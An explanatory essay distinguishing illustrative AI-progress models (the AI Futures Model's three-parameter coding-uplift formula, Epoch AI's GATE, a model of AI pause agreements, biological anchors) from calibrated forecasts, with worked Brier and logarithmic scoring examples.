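# Illustrative AI forecasting models and calibrated forecasts: how they differ and what calibration would require

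## How a model of AI progress turns assumptions into dates

Forecasting models of AI progress are sets of equations that researchers use to estimate when AI systems will reach a milestone, such as doing all the programming at the company that built them. The modeller supplies numbers for quantities like the growth of computing power, and the equations return a date or a curve showing how likely each date is. Many of these models are illustrative, meaning that the modeller chose the numbers by judgement or to show how a mechanism behaves. A calibrated forecast can look identical on the page, but it has a track record. Someone has compared the forecaster's stated probabilities with what happened and found that events given a 70% chance happened roughly 70% of the time.

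Statements about a town's future can be projections, scenarios, forecasts or conditional forecasts. "If the population grows by 2% a year, it will be 22% larger in ten years" is a projection. It follows from the assumed growth rate, whether or not the town actually grows that fast. A story in which a factory opens in the third year and the suburbs fill up is a scenario, a course of events that someone chose to examine, usually without giving it a probability. "There is a 70% chance that the town will have more than 50,000 people in 2036" is a forecast, and the 2036 census will provide evidence for or against it. Adding "if the factory opens" makes it a conditional forecast, which nobody can score unless the factory opens.

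The numbers that go into a model's equations are its parameters. A modeller who is unsure of a parameter's value can give it a probability distribution, which spreads the probability over a range of values. The median of a distribution is the value with half the probability on each side, and the mode is the single most likely value. A tenth of the probability lies below the 10th percentile and nine tenths below the 90th. For dates, the median usually falls later than the mode, because an event that has not happened yet cannot happen before today but can happen decades after the mode.

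The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, has published a scenario and then a model. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in mid-2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a dated story of superhuman AI with two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". They called it their best guess and one of many possible futures. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that people who talked about an AI takeover rarely worked out what it would look like. The year in the title was the one the authors considered most likely (their mode). Their medians were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

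The AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model on 31 December 2025. The model is a system of equations on a public website where visitors can change the parameters. One of its main outputs is the date of Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The first version estimated that date by extending a trend in "time horizon", which the research group METR measures as the length of programming tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person.

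### Three numbers and a date

Some models of this kind, such as Epoch AI's economic model GATE, have so many parameters that it is hard to see which assumption produced the date. In August 2026 the project published a model with only three parameters. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call it the best simple model for predicting when Automated Coder will arrive.

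The model runs on coding uplift, U, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. At U = 1 AI makes no difference. At U = 2 an engineer with AI does in one hour what would otherwise take two. Subtracting 1 leaves the part of the speed that AI adds, and the authors assume that this part, U − 1, doubles at a fixed interval D. Automated Coder arrives when U reaches a threshold T. The wait is therefore

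wait = D × log₂((T − 1) / (U − 1))

where the logarithm counts how many doublings lie between today's value and the threshold.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. U − 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19/1) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028, the same month the project's web calculator shows for these inputs.

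Changing one input at a time shows how much each of them matters.

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Wait in months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians (U = 2, D = 5, T = 20) | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |
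| Threshold of 32 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

The doubling time multiplies the whole wait, so a 30% error in it produces a 30% error in the wait. The other two inputs, the threshold and present uplift, are inside the logarithm, so errors in them matter less. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months. People disagree so widely about present uplift, however, that it still moves the date by years. Lifland and colleagues now prefer uplift to time horizon partly because the exact uplift threshold matters so little, whereas nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

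### Where the inputs come from

The formula requires the speed-up of programmers inside a leading AI company in August 2026. No one has measured that directly, and the available evidence lies on either side of it.

The low figures come from an experiment in which METR (2026) paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects, allowed AI on a random selection of their tasks, and compared the times. AI cut the time by 18% (an uplift of about 1.2) for ten developers who had taken part in an earlier METR study and by 4% (about 1.04) for the newcomers. The confidence intervals are wide, from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably higher, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and some of the keenest users would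 not take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound.

Both intervals also include the possibility that AI slows developers down, as METR found in early 2025, when tasks took 19% longer with AI. The formula gives no date in that case, because U is below 1 and no number of doublings will bring a negative U − 1 to 19.

The high figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, which the company reported in April 2026 in the system card (the safety and capability report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Staff estimates of their productivity gain, compared with having no AI at all, varied widely and had a geometric mean of about 4x. It is hard to know what they meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out one reading, in which Anthropic would be equally happy to give up its AI if every technical employee could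 magically work four hours for each hour they work now. METR warns that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable. Kokotajlo also had a private estimate of 1.7x from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which covered AI research labour in general and so presumably understates the speed-up in coding. Kokotajlo chose his figure of 2 by judging how much to believe each of these.

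The doubling time is based on the same sort of survey. According to a footnote by the AI Futures Project, Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25x with a September 2025 model and 4x with Mythos Preview seven months later. U − 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings of roughly two months each. However, the two surveys do not match well, because the 1.25x is a median among people chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean from a different survey.

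Two adjustments then lengthen the doubling time from the original two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's capability scores, so the authors date it as if it had arrived on trend, which raises the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised it further, to 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose subjective sense is that uplift grows more slowly. With a doubling time of two months, the wait would have been 8.5 months instead of 21. The authors concede that the staff probably exaggerate, but argue that this would distort the growth rate only if the exaggeration were itself growing. That is right if people overstate U − 1 by a constant proportion, but two surveys are too few to tell whether they do.

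No survey gives a value for the threshold. The full AI Futures Model puts the uplift at Automated Coder at 32x in its median case. The small model uses 20x because AI can also get coding done in ways less efficient than a human's, which the full model ignores. A reader of the post objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that a company could do without its programmers, since any multiple of zero human work is still zero. A 20x uplift does limit how much work is left to people, because if they still had to do more than a twentieth of the original work at the old speed, the uplift would be below 20x. But the company may be unable to do without that remaining work, and the small model can't show whether it could.

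### From one date to a curve

So far each set of inputs has given one date. To get a curve, a modeller states how likely the various inputs are and works out the date for each combination. Suppose someone considers present uplifts of 1.2, 2 and 4 equally likely, and doubling times of 3.5, 5 and 7 months equally likely too, and leaves the threshold at 20. These are the nine possible waits, in months:

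| Present uplift | Doubling in 3.5 months | Doubling in 5 months | Doubling in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 46 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 19 |

The median is 21 months. Six of the nine waits are shorter than two years, so this person can announce a 67% probability of Automated Coder by August 2028. The shortest wait is 12 months below the median and the longest is 25 months above it, so the curve has a long tail on the late side. Suppose a sceptic who distrusts the staff survey replaces the uplift of 4 with METR's 1.04. The bottom row becomes 31, 44 and 62 months. Without any new fact about AI, the median moves to 31 months and the probability of Automated Coder by August 2028 falls to 33%.

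A Monte Carlo simulation does the same thing on a larger scale. A computer draws a value for every parameter from its distribution, runs the equations, records the date of the milestone and starts again, often thousands of times. The model's probability that the milestone will arrive before 2030 is the share of runs in which it does.

The full AI Futures Model produces its curves in the same way but is more complex. The growth of computing power and research staff can change over time, and AI that speeds up research brings later AI sooner. The doubling time of U − 1 also shrinks as Automated Coder approaches, because of how the model represents the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The model can locate the milestone using uplift, time horizon or the leading AI company's revenue, and each author chooses a weight for each method. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo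 slightly more confident. But the same people had picked the parameters for all three. Although they tried not to look at results while choosing, they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland did see the simple model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

The authors then adjust the output by hand for what the model leaves out, and call the result an all-things-considered forecast. Brendan Halstead, for example, found the model's 70% for Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and cut it to 60%. These were their forecasts in August 2026:

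| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three used the same equations. Their early dates nearly agree, but their late dates are forty years apart. Part of the long tail comes from the model itself. The AI Futures Project told a reader that computing power and human labour grow more slowly in the model's later years, so the same uncertainty about progress spreads over more years.

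The authors had moved their forecasts within three months. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. That is a much larger effect than a coding uplift of 1.7. In April, Anthropic had estimated that its staff's 4x uplift sped up overall progress by less than 2x. Even in Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress by November had less than a 4% chance. All the authors now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers, a later milestone than Automated Coder, to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development.

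It is hard to say how heavily this should count against the August curves. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Events with a 4% chance also happen about once in 25 times. The August forecasts were conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so if a government slowed it down, they could not be scored. A modeller who only wanted to show what follows from some assumptions can change the inputs and redraw the curve, but one who meant 4% as a probability has to account for the result. How to judge the curve therefore depends on which of these it was meant to be.

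## What makes a forecasting model illustrative

A model is illustrative if its author chose the parameters to show how a mechanism behaves and does not claim that the output is the likely future. For example, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses mathematics to study how long an AI takeoff would last if each advance made the next one come sooner. In its worked example, capability reaches infinity after 16.65 months if progress comes in countless tiny steps. If progress comes as a few large ideas, the date is far less certain, and the chance of capability reaching infinity within a year is 14% to 20%. The paper labels these numbers "illustrations of the theorems, not forecasts of AI development".

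The definition covers both where the parameters come from and what the author claims, but the author's claim decides whether a model is illustrative. Kokotajlo chose a present coding uplift of 2 by judgement and still offered the resulting date as a forecast. A demographer could take a country's well-measured birth and death rates, hold them constant for 500 years and show the population shrinking to almost nothing, without expecting that to happen. The source of the parameters shows how much support a stronger claim would have.

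### Measured, fitted, elicited and stipulated values

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy built around a feedback loop. Investment buys chips and pays for research that makes chips and software more efficient. The extra computing power trains AI that can do more of the tasks people do now, and runs more copies of it. Output rises, which leaves more to invest in AI. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to maximise the lifetime wellbeing of a typical household.

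Epoch AI lists about 35 parameters in the documentation and explains each default value. Some of the values are measured, such as world output and the number of workers, which come from World Bank statistics. The rate at which AI chips wear out, 30% a year, comes from the failure records of 18,688 graphics processors in a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. This is a good measurement, but the chips were older and in a different kind of machine.

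Other values are fitted, meaning the modeller adjusts them until the model reproduces a chosen number. GATE's equation for chip research contains a multiplier set so that chip efficiency initially grows at its current rate, which Epoch AI estimates at 27.5% a year. The model also starts with 10% of tasks already automated, to match the share of world output now spent on running computers.

A modeller can also ask experts for values, as Anthropic did when it asked its staff how much AI speeds them up. GATE's most important parameter is the amount of computation needed to train AI that can do every task, counting better software as extra computation. Epoch AI took the parameter's central value, 10^36.5 operations, from an expert's judgement in a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. That is about 60 billion times the computation used in the largest training run at the start of 2025. Epoch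 AI treats anything from 10^33 to 10^41 as possible.

Finally, a modeller can set a value by assumption. In GATE, an exponent sets how quickly costs rise when the economy expands its stock of chips rapidly. The exponent is 2 for ordinary capital. Epoch AI chose 4 for chips because it assumed that chip factories are substantially harder to expand.

Many values in the model combine measurement with judgement. The best data Epoch AI could find on how research effort improves software came from Stockfish, a chess program, and gave a figure of 0.4. Epoch AI multiplied this by 0.35, because doubling a research budget does not double the research done, and used the result for both AI software and chip design. Applying the chess measurement to AI is a judgement. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper that shares the model's name, acknowledges that there is "very limited empirical evidence" for many of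 the key parameters.

### A default run that its makers do not believe

With its default values, GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call this extremely unlikely, although both helped to build the model. The model's planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Two outside economists, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, who discussed the model in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand.

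Someone trying to forecast growth would have changed Epoch AI's model until its output was believable. Epoch AI built three optional features that slow growth. They make AI developers invest less because others share the benefits, make investors unsure how much AI can automate, and stop workers from moving to new tasks. Even with all three on, growth reaches 12% a year by the time AI has automated 40% of tasks. Epoch AI left these features off by default. Potlogea and Ho worried that the more they restrained the model, the more they would be forcing it to give a result they wanted.

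Epoch AI says in the documentation that the outputs are not its forecasts. It calls them "conditional forecasts", but "projections" would be more accurate because one of the conditions, a single planner who allocates the world's output, will never be met.

Epoch AI recommends using the model for qualitative conclusions instead. Potlogea and Ho conclude from it that economic growth can speed up dramatically long before AI can do everything. In the default run, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. They also conclude that far larger investments in AI than today's could pay for themselves.

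Qualitative conclusions are not necessarily safer than numbers. GATE's conclusion about growth depends on how badly the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest of the economy, which the model represents with a single constant parameter. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised the model highly but called this a significant limitation. AI that helps experienced workers today may supervise or replace them later, and Golub suspected that many of the qualitative predictions would be fragile if the parameter could change over time. Potlogea and Ho found that even much tighter bottlenecks usually fail to prevent a growth surge, but they tested this by setting the parameter to other constant values, so their result does not address Golub's concern about change over time.

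The other reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, thought the model was too conservative. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt objects to "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. A run that the website presented as the 95th percentile was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's own median, and changing the parameters did not seem to fix this. Benzell, by contrast, thought that a model should at least allow for a future without a takeoff. Even with the website's highest allowed value for the computation that full automation needs, the world economy still grew by 10% in 2030.

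One reason Potlogea and Ho give for taking GATE's results seriously is that some critics think its predictions are too fast and others think they are too slow. That is a weak reason, because the critics are talking about different things. GATE could overestimate how quickly the economy absorbs AI and also underestimate how quickly AI improves.

### What illustrative models are for

A model that gives no believable date can still show which assumptions matter. Epoch AI found that GATE's results depend most on the computation needed for full automation, on how early along the way partial automation begins, and on how much research improves chips and software. Fradkin changed the parameter for when partial automation begins from 55% to 40%, so that AI needs about forty times as much computation before it can do a fifth of all tasks. This moved the growth surge from 2027 to 2028. Fradkin found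 it suspicious that a parameter about which "no one has a clue" affects the results so much. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust the date, and it also shows researchers what to measure next.

Writing a model down also gives critics something specific to dispute. Golub makes this point about GATE's equations, many of which are controversial, and Fradkin thought the model was most useful for helping economists and technologists understand each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the same argument for scenarios with dated milestones, because critics then have to say which step is implausible. But it also reports the reply that a scenario can be implausible even if each step is plausible. For example, ten independent steps that are each 90% likely have a 35% chance of all happening.

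Illustrative models can also locate thresholds, the points at which a small change in an input produces a different kind of result. This was the main purpose of *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), in which Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development.

In Gan's model, one country is six months ahead. Both countries pause AI development but keep adding computing power. If the trailing country starts cheating on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it starts after two years, it has more computing power and needs only 5.74 months. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and respond. As the time to catch up shrinks, deterring cheating takes more intensive monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. With Gan's numbers, this happens in month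 18.9.

That date comes from a short calculation. Gan gives each country a payoff of 1 if both race, 2.5 if both pause, and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it. Pausing is therefore worth 1.5 more than racing, and successful cheating is worth 2.2 more. Monitoring costs 27 for each discovery per month that it can be expected to make. The shortest warning time that can sustain the agreement is

warning time = (27 / 1.5) × ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 6.89 months

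where the first factor is the cost of monitoring relative to the gain from the agreement and the logarithm measures the temptation to cheat. The time needed to catch up drops below 6.89 months in month 18.9. The payoffs depend on how much a country values survival and how much it values control over AI, and Gan writes that no evidence guides either number. The monitoring cost is illustrative too.

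Gan then changes the inputs one at a time:

| Change | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 (the last month the model covers) |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race instead of 50% | 10.8 |
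| An unrestrained takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Month 18.9 should not be used for planning because, as Gan notes, the date comes from chosen inputs, although the clock comes from the physics. Comparing the rows is more useful. In this model, the much-debated speed of an unrestrained takeoff hardly affects the agreement, but the agreement becomes impossible from the start once the monitoring cost reaches some level between the baseline and twice the baseline.

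The date is based on payoffs that assume a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if both race. Elsewhere in the model, Gan's simulations give 2.3% for a three-year pause and 80% for a race. With those figures, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so deadly that the leader would rather put up with cheating than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating.

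### Fitting is not calibration

Gan lists the source of each input in a table. The doubling of computing power every six months is an assumption. Three other numbers are scenario targets that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project: a takeoff of 18 months, a 75% probability of catastrophe if the takeoff goes ahead at full speed, and a 40% probability under stricter safety rules. Gan then fitted further parameters so that the model would match these targets.

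One of the model's parameters is the speed at which safety research makes AI safer. The model adds up the danger in each month to get a total hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to a hazard of 1.39, and 40% to 0.51. Gan assumed that the 40% describes a takeoff that begins after a 12-month pause for safety research, and solved for the research speed that would lower the hazard from 1.39 to 0.51. That speed is 0.086 units of safety knowledge a month, which cuts the danger by 64% in a year.

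The model now reproduces the 40% exactly. A research speed of about 0.037 would have reproduced a target of 60% just as exactly. A modeller who can adjust a free parameter can match almost any target, so the match is no evidence that real safety research works at the fitted speed. Gan writes that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk.

Like most economists, Gan calls this procedure calibration. Among forecasters, calling a 75% forecast calibrated requires a track record, which nobody has for AI catastrophes. A reader who knows only the forecasters' meaning could easily misunderstand what a "calibrated" model of catastrophe is.

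Economists' use of the term "calibration" goes back largely to Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, whose *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982) set out to explain booms and recessions. They took many of their parameters from studies of households and firms and from long-run averages, then tested how well the model reproduced the American economy's fluctuations. In *The Computational Experiment* (1996) they compared the procedure to marking a thermometer. The maker marks 0 in icy water and 100 in boiling water, then trusts the readings in between.

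A thermometer can be calibrated in icy water because the water's temperature is known. Kydland and Prescott similarly fitted their model to statistics about a real economy, whereas Gan's targets are themselves judgements. Even good statistics may not be enough. In *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration* (1996), Lars Hansen and James Heckman objected that modellers had no stock of estimates ready to use in a new model, because an estimate from one setting may not hold in another. GATE runs into this problem when it uses a chess program to set the returns to chip research. Hansen and Heckman wanted modellers to show routinely how far their results changed with the parameters.

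A forecasting model can be checked by comparing its probabilities with outcomes that were not used to fit it, much as a manufacturer can check a thermometer against another one at 50 degrees.

### A borderline case: biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report, from which Epoch AI took its figure for full automation, is harder to classify. Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train such an AI and when someone could afford it. The estimates start from biological reference points, or anchors, such as the size of the human brain and all the computation that animals performed during evolution.

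*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects Cotra's estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra's best guess was an 18% chance by 2036, with a median of 2050. Conservative assumptions gave 2% and 2090, and aggressive ones gave 45% and 2040.

Some of Cotra's explanations make these numbers sound like a projection. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, quotes several of them in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Cotra wrote that the model estimates the probability that the computation needed to train transformative AI with the methods of the time will be affordable, assuming business as usual. It does not directly estimate the probability of transformative AI. Cotra expected the model's probabilities to be too high in the short term, because of other obstacles, and too low in the long term, because someone would probably have found another way to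 build transformative AI. But Cotra also thought it most reasonable to read the probabilities as a "rough central estimate" of when transformative AI would arrive, which makes them a forecast.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended a different reading of the report. Karnofsky agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI as the report assumed, by brute-force training of one enormous model, and that computing power was probably not the only obstacle. But Karnofsky argued that by 2060 even the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing would be affordable, and researchers would have had 40 years to work on the other obstacles. Karnofsky would therefore be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

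Setting a bound of this kind takes less knowledge than predicting a date. If one expensive method is available by 2060, someone will use it or a cheaper one, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which method will succeed. But the expensive method has to work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubted that it would, and expected the language models of the time to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, however large they became. Karnofsky thought something not too different from those models was a strong contender.

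Karnofsky's side of that argument has held up better. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra's report with correctly predicting that larger models would keep improving. It also concludes that a timeline centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", now that most of the dates under discussion fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Whether an early arrival would count against the report depends on how one reads it. If the report projects when computation becomes affordable, an early arrival would not count against it. If it gives a central estimate of 2050, that estimate would look poor, though not absurd, since Cotra gave an 18% chance of arrival by 2036. Karnofsky's lower bound on the probability of arrival by 2060 would hold easily. But he also set upper bounds, and had little sympathy for anyone who gave more than a 50% chance by 2036, so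 an arrival before then would be some evidence against that ceiling.

Karnofsky went further and gave probabilities of at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. He did not calculate the 50% from an equation. He usually means 60% to 65% by "mildly surprised" but chose a lower number here because such a striking claim bears a burden of proof. These are forecasts, and he would be accountable for them even if Cotra's model were purely illustrative.

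### Is it only a matter of degree?

One could object that every forecast is conditional. A weather forecaster assumes that the equations for the atmosphere are right, just as Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing, so perhaps illustrative models and forecasts differ only in how reliable their assumptions are. The quality of the inputs does vary by degree, as the mixture in GATE shows.

A forecaster is responsible for assumptions that fail, but someone presenting an illustrative model is not. If a forecaster keeps announcing a 70% chance of rain and it usually stays dry, the forecaster is wrong, even if the cause is that the equations handle clouds badly. If computing power stopped growing during a pause, Gan's month 18.9 would not apply, but Gan would not have been wrong. A forecaster has to estimate how likely the assumptions are to fail and include that in the probability. Halstead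 did this when cutting the AI Futures Model's 70% for Automated Coder to 60%. The forecast still assumed that nobody slows AI development, but Halstead is responsible for its other assumptions.

A practical test is whether the author would bet at the stated odds. Halstead would presumably bet at 60% but not at 70%, so the model's raw output was not Halstead's forecast. Cotra might have bet at close to the report's odds. Potlogea and Ho would not bet on 23% growth. The test has limits, because people refuse bets for many reasons, and nobody could collect on a bet that AI will destroy civilisation.

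Another consideration is which outcomes would count against the model. Growth of 3% in the world economy in 2027 need not surprise anyone at Epoch AI. The gap between GATE's recommended investment and actual spending is a bigger problem. Potlogea and Ho admit that they do not know why the recommended figure is so much higher, and that the model may be badly wrong somewhere. They still take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little. If a mismatch can be explained as a real-world mistake as easily as an error in the model, observations do little to test the model.

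Authors should answer both questions before the outcome is known, since it is easy to decide afterwards that a failed forecast was only an illustration. Calling a model illustrative also does not cover every conclusion drawn from it. Potlogea and Ho do not offer GATE's numbers as forecasts, but they conclude that anyone who gives less than a 1% chance to growth above 30% a year this century is probably miscalibrated. That is a claim about probability, and they cannot defend it by saying that the model was only meant to illustrate.

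## What calibration means and how it is scored

Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so one dry day after a 70% forecast of rain proves little. To check a forecaster's calibration, someone has to gather all the events to which the forecaster gave 70% and count how many happened. A reliability table shows these counts for every probability the forecaster used. This one covers 100 yes-or-no forecasts by an imaginary forecaster:

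| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% |

The forecaster is calibrated at 10% and 50% but overconfident at 90%. Real forecasters can do far worse, especially on long-range forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied ten-year forecasts about world politics and financial markets from 1985 to 2005. According to Foster and Vohra's *Calibration* (2011), optimists gave a 65% chance to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time.

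Few forecasters limit themselves to three numbers, so whoever draws up the table usually has to group similar forecasts, such as everything from 65% to 75%. Very small groups are misleading. In a group of one, the observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would seem far off.

### The Brier score

It is easier to compare forecasters with a single number than with a table. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the standard one in 1950. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average squared error over all N forecasts:

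Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and the forecaster in the table scores 0.170.

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the events. It equals b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, the share of all the events that happened. Here 44 of the 100 events happened, so uncertainty is 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.246.

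Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Only the 90% row, which holds 40% of the forecasts, has a gap:

reliability = 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.75)² = 0.009

Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between each row's observed frequency and the base rate:

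resolution = 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.44)² + 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.44)² + 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.44)² = 0.085

Together they give 0.009 − 0.085 + 0.246 = 0.170.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the parts are differences between scores. If the forecaster had said 75% whenever they said 90%, the score would have been 0.161. That improvement of 0.009 is the reliability term. Answering 44% to every question would have scored 0.246, and the resolution is the 0.085 difference between that score and 0.161.

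The person who always answers 44% is perfectly calibrated but scores much worse than the overconfident forecaster. Miscalibration is also easier to repair than poor resolution, because a reader who knows the overconfident forecaster's record can treat each future "90%" as 75%. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that such a statistical correction can fix reliability but cannot improve resolution.

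The base rate is often too easy a benchmark. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a similar score measured in degrees. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees compared with the average for the whole period. But summers were getting warmer, and resolution fell to 0.043 degrees compared with a simple forecast based on the previous summer. AI capabilities have a much stronger trend, so a forecaster who beats a long-run average may have noticed only that AI is improving.

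### Why honest forecasts score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

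Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if p = q. If errors weren't squared, the rule would reward exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely would expect an average error of 0.42 by reporting 70%, but only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

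The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is −ln(p), where p is now the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing near-certain errors much more heavily. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 99.9% instead of 90% raises the Brier penalty from 0.81 to almost 1, but triples the logarithmic penalty, from 2.3 to 6.9. A forecaster who gives 100% to something that does not happen gets an infinite logarithmic penalty.

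Two proper scores can therefore rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose 19 out of 20 events happen, and one forecaster gave each of them 99.9% while another gave each 80%. The first forecaster has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.050 against 0.070, but the second has the better logarithmic score, 0.29 against 0.35. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such differences in how imperfect forecasters are ranked can persist however much data there is, so the choice of score should depend on what the forecasts are for. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

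Calibration depends less on the choice of scoring rule. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that any method whose Brier miscalibration shrinks to zero is also calibrated under every other proper score with a bounded penalty. The result does not cover the logarithmic score, whose penalty is unbounded.

Foster and Hart also show how much someone can lose by acting on miscalibrated forecasts. Suppose a company can take a precaution that costs $80 and saves $100 if the event happens. The precaution is worthwhile if the event has more than an 80% chance. If the forecast is 90%, the company takes the precaution and expects to gain an average of $10. But if events with that forecast happen only 75% of the time, it loses an average of $5. Had the forecast been 75%, the company would have skipped the precaution and avoided that loss. Foster and Hart prove that this avoidable loss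 equals the miscalibration when the score is measured in the decision-maker's gains and losses.

### Forecasts of a quantity or a date

A date forecast is a probability distribution, but the event happens on only one day. Statisticians check such forecasts using the probability integral transform, which is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual date or any earlier one. If Automated Coder arrived in April 2030, this probability would be 0.9 in Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast and just above 0.5 in Lifland's.

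Over many forecasts, the positions should be spread evenly, with a tenth of them between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. If a forecaster's distributions are too narrow, too many outcomes land near 0 and 1, and a histogram of the positions is U-shaped. If the distributions are too wide, the positions bunch in the middle. If the forecaster usually expects events too early, the histogram slopes upwards towards 1.

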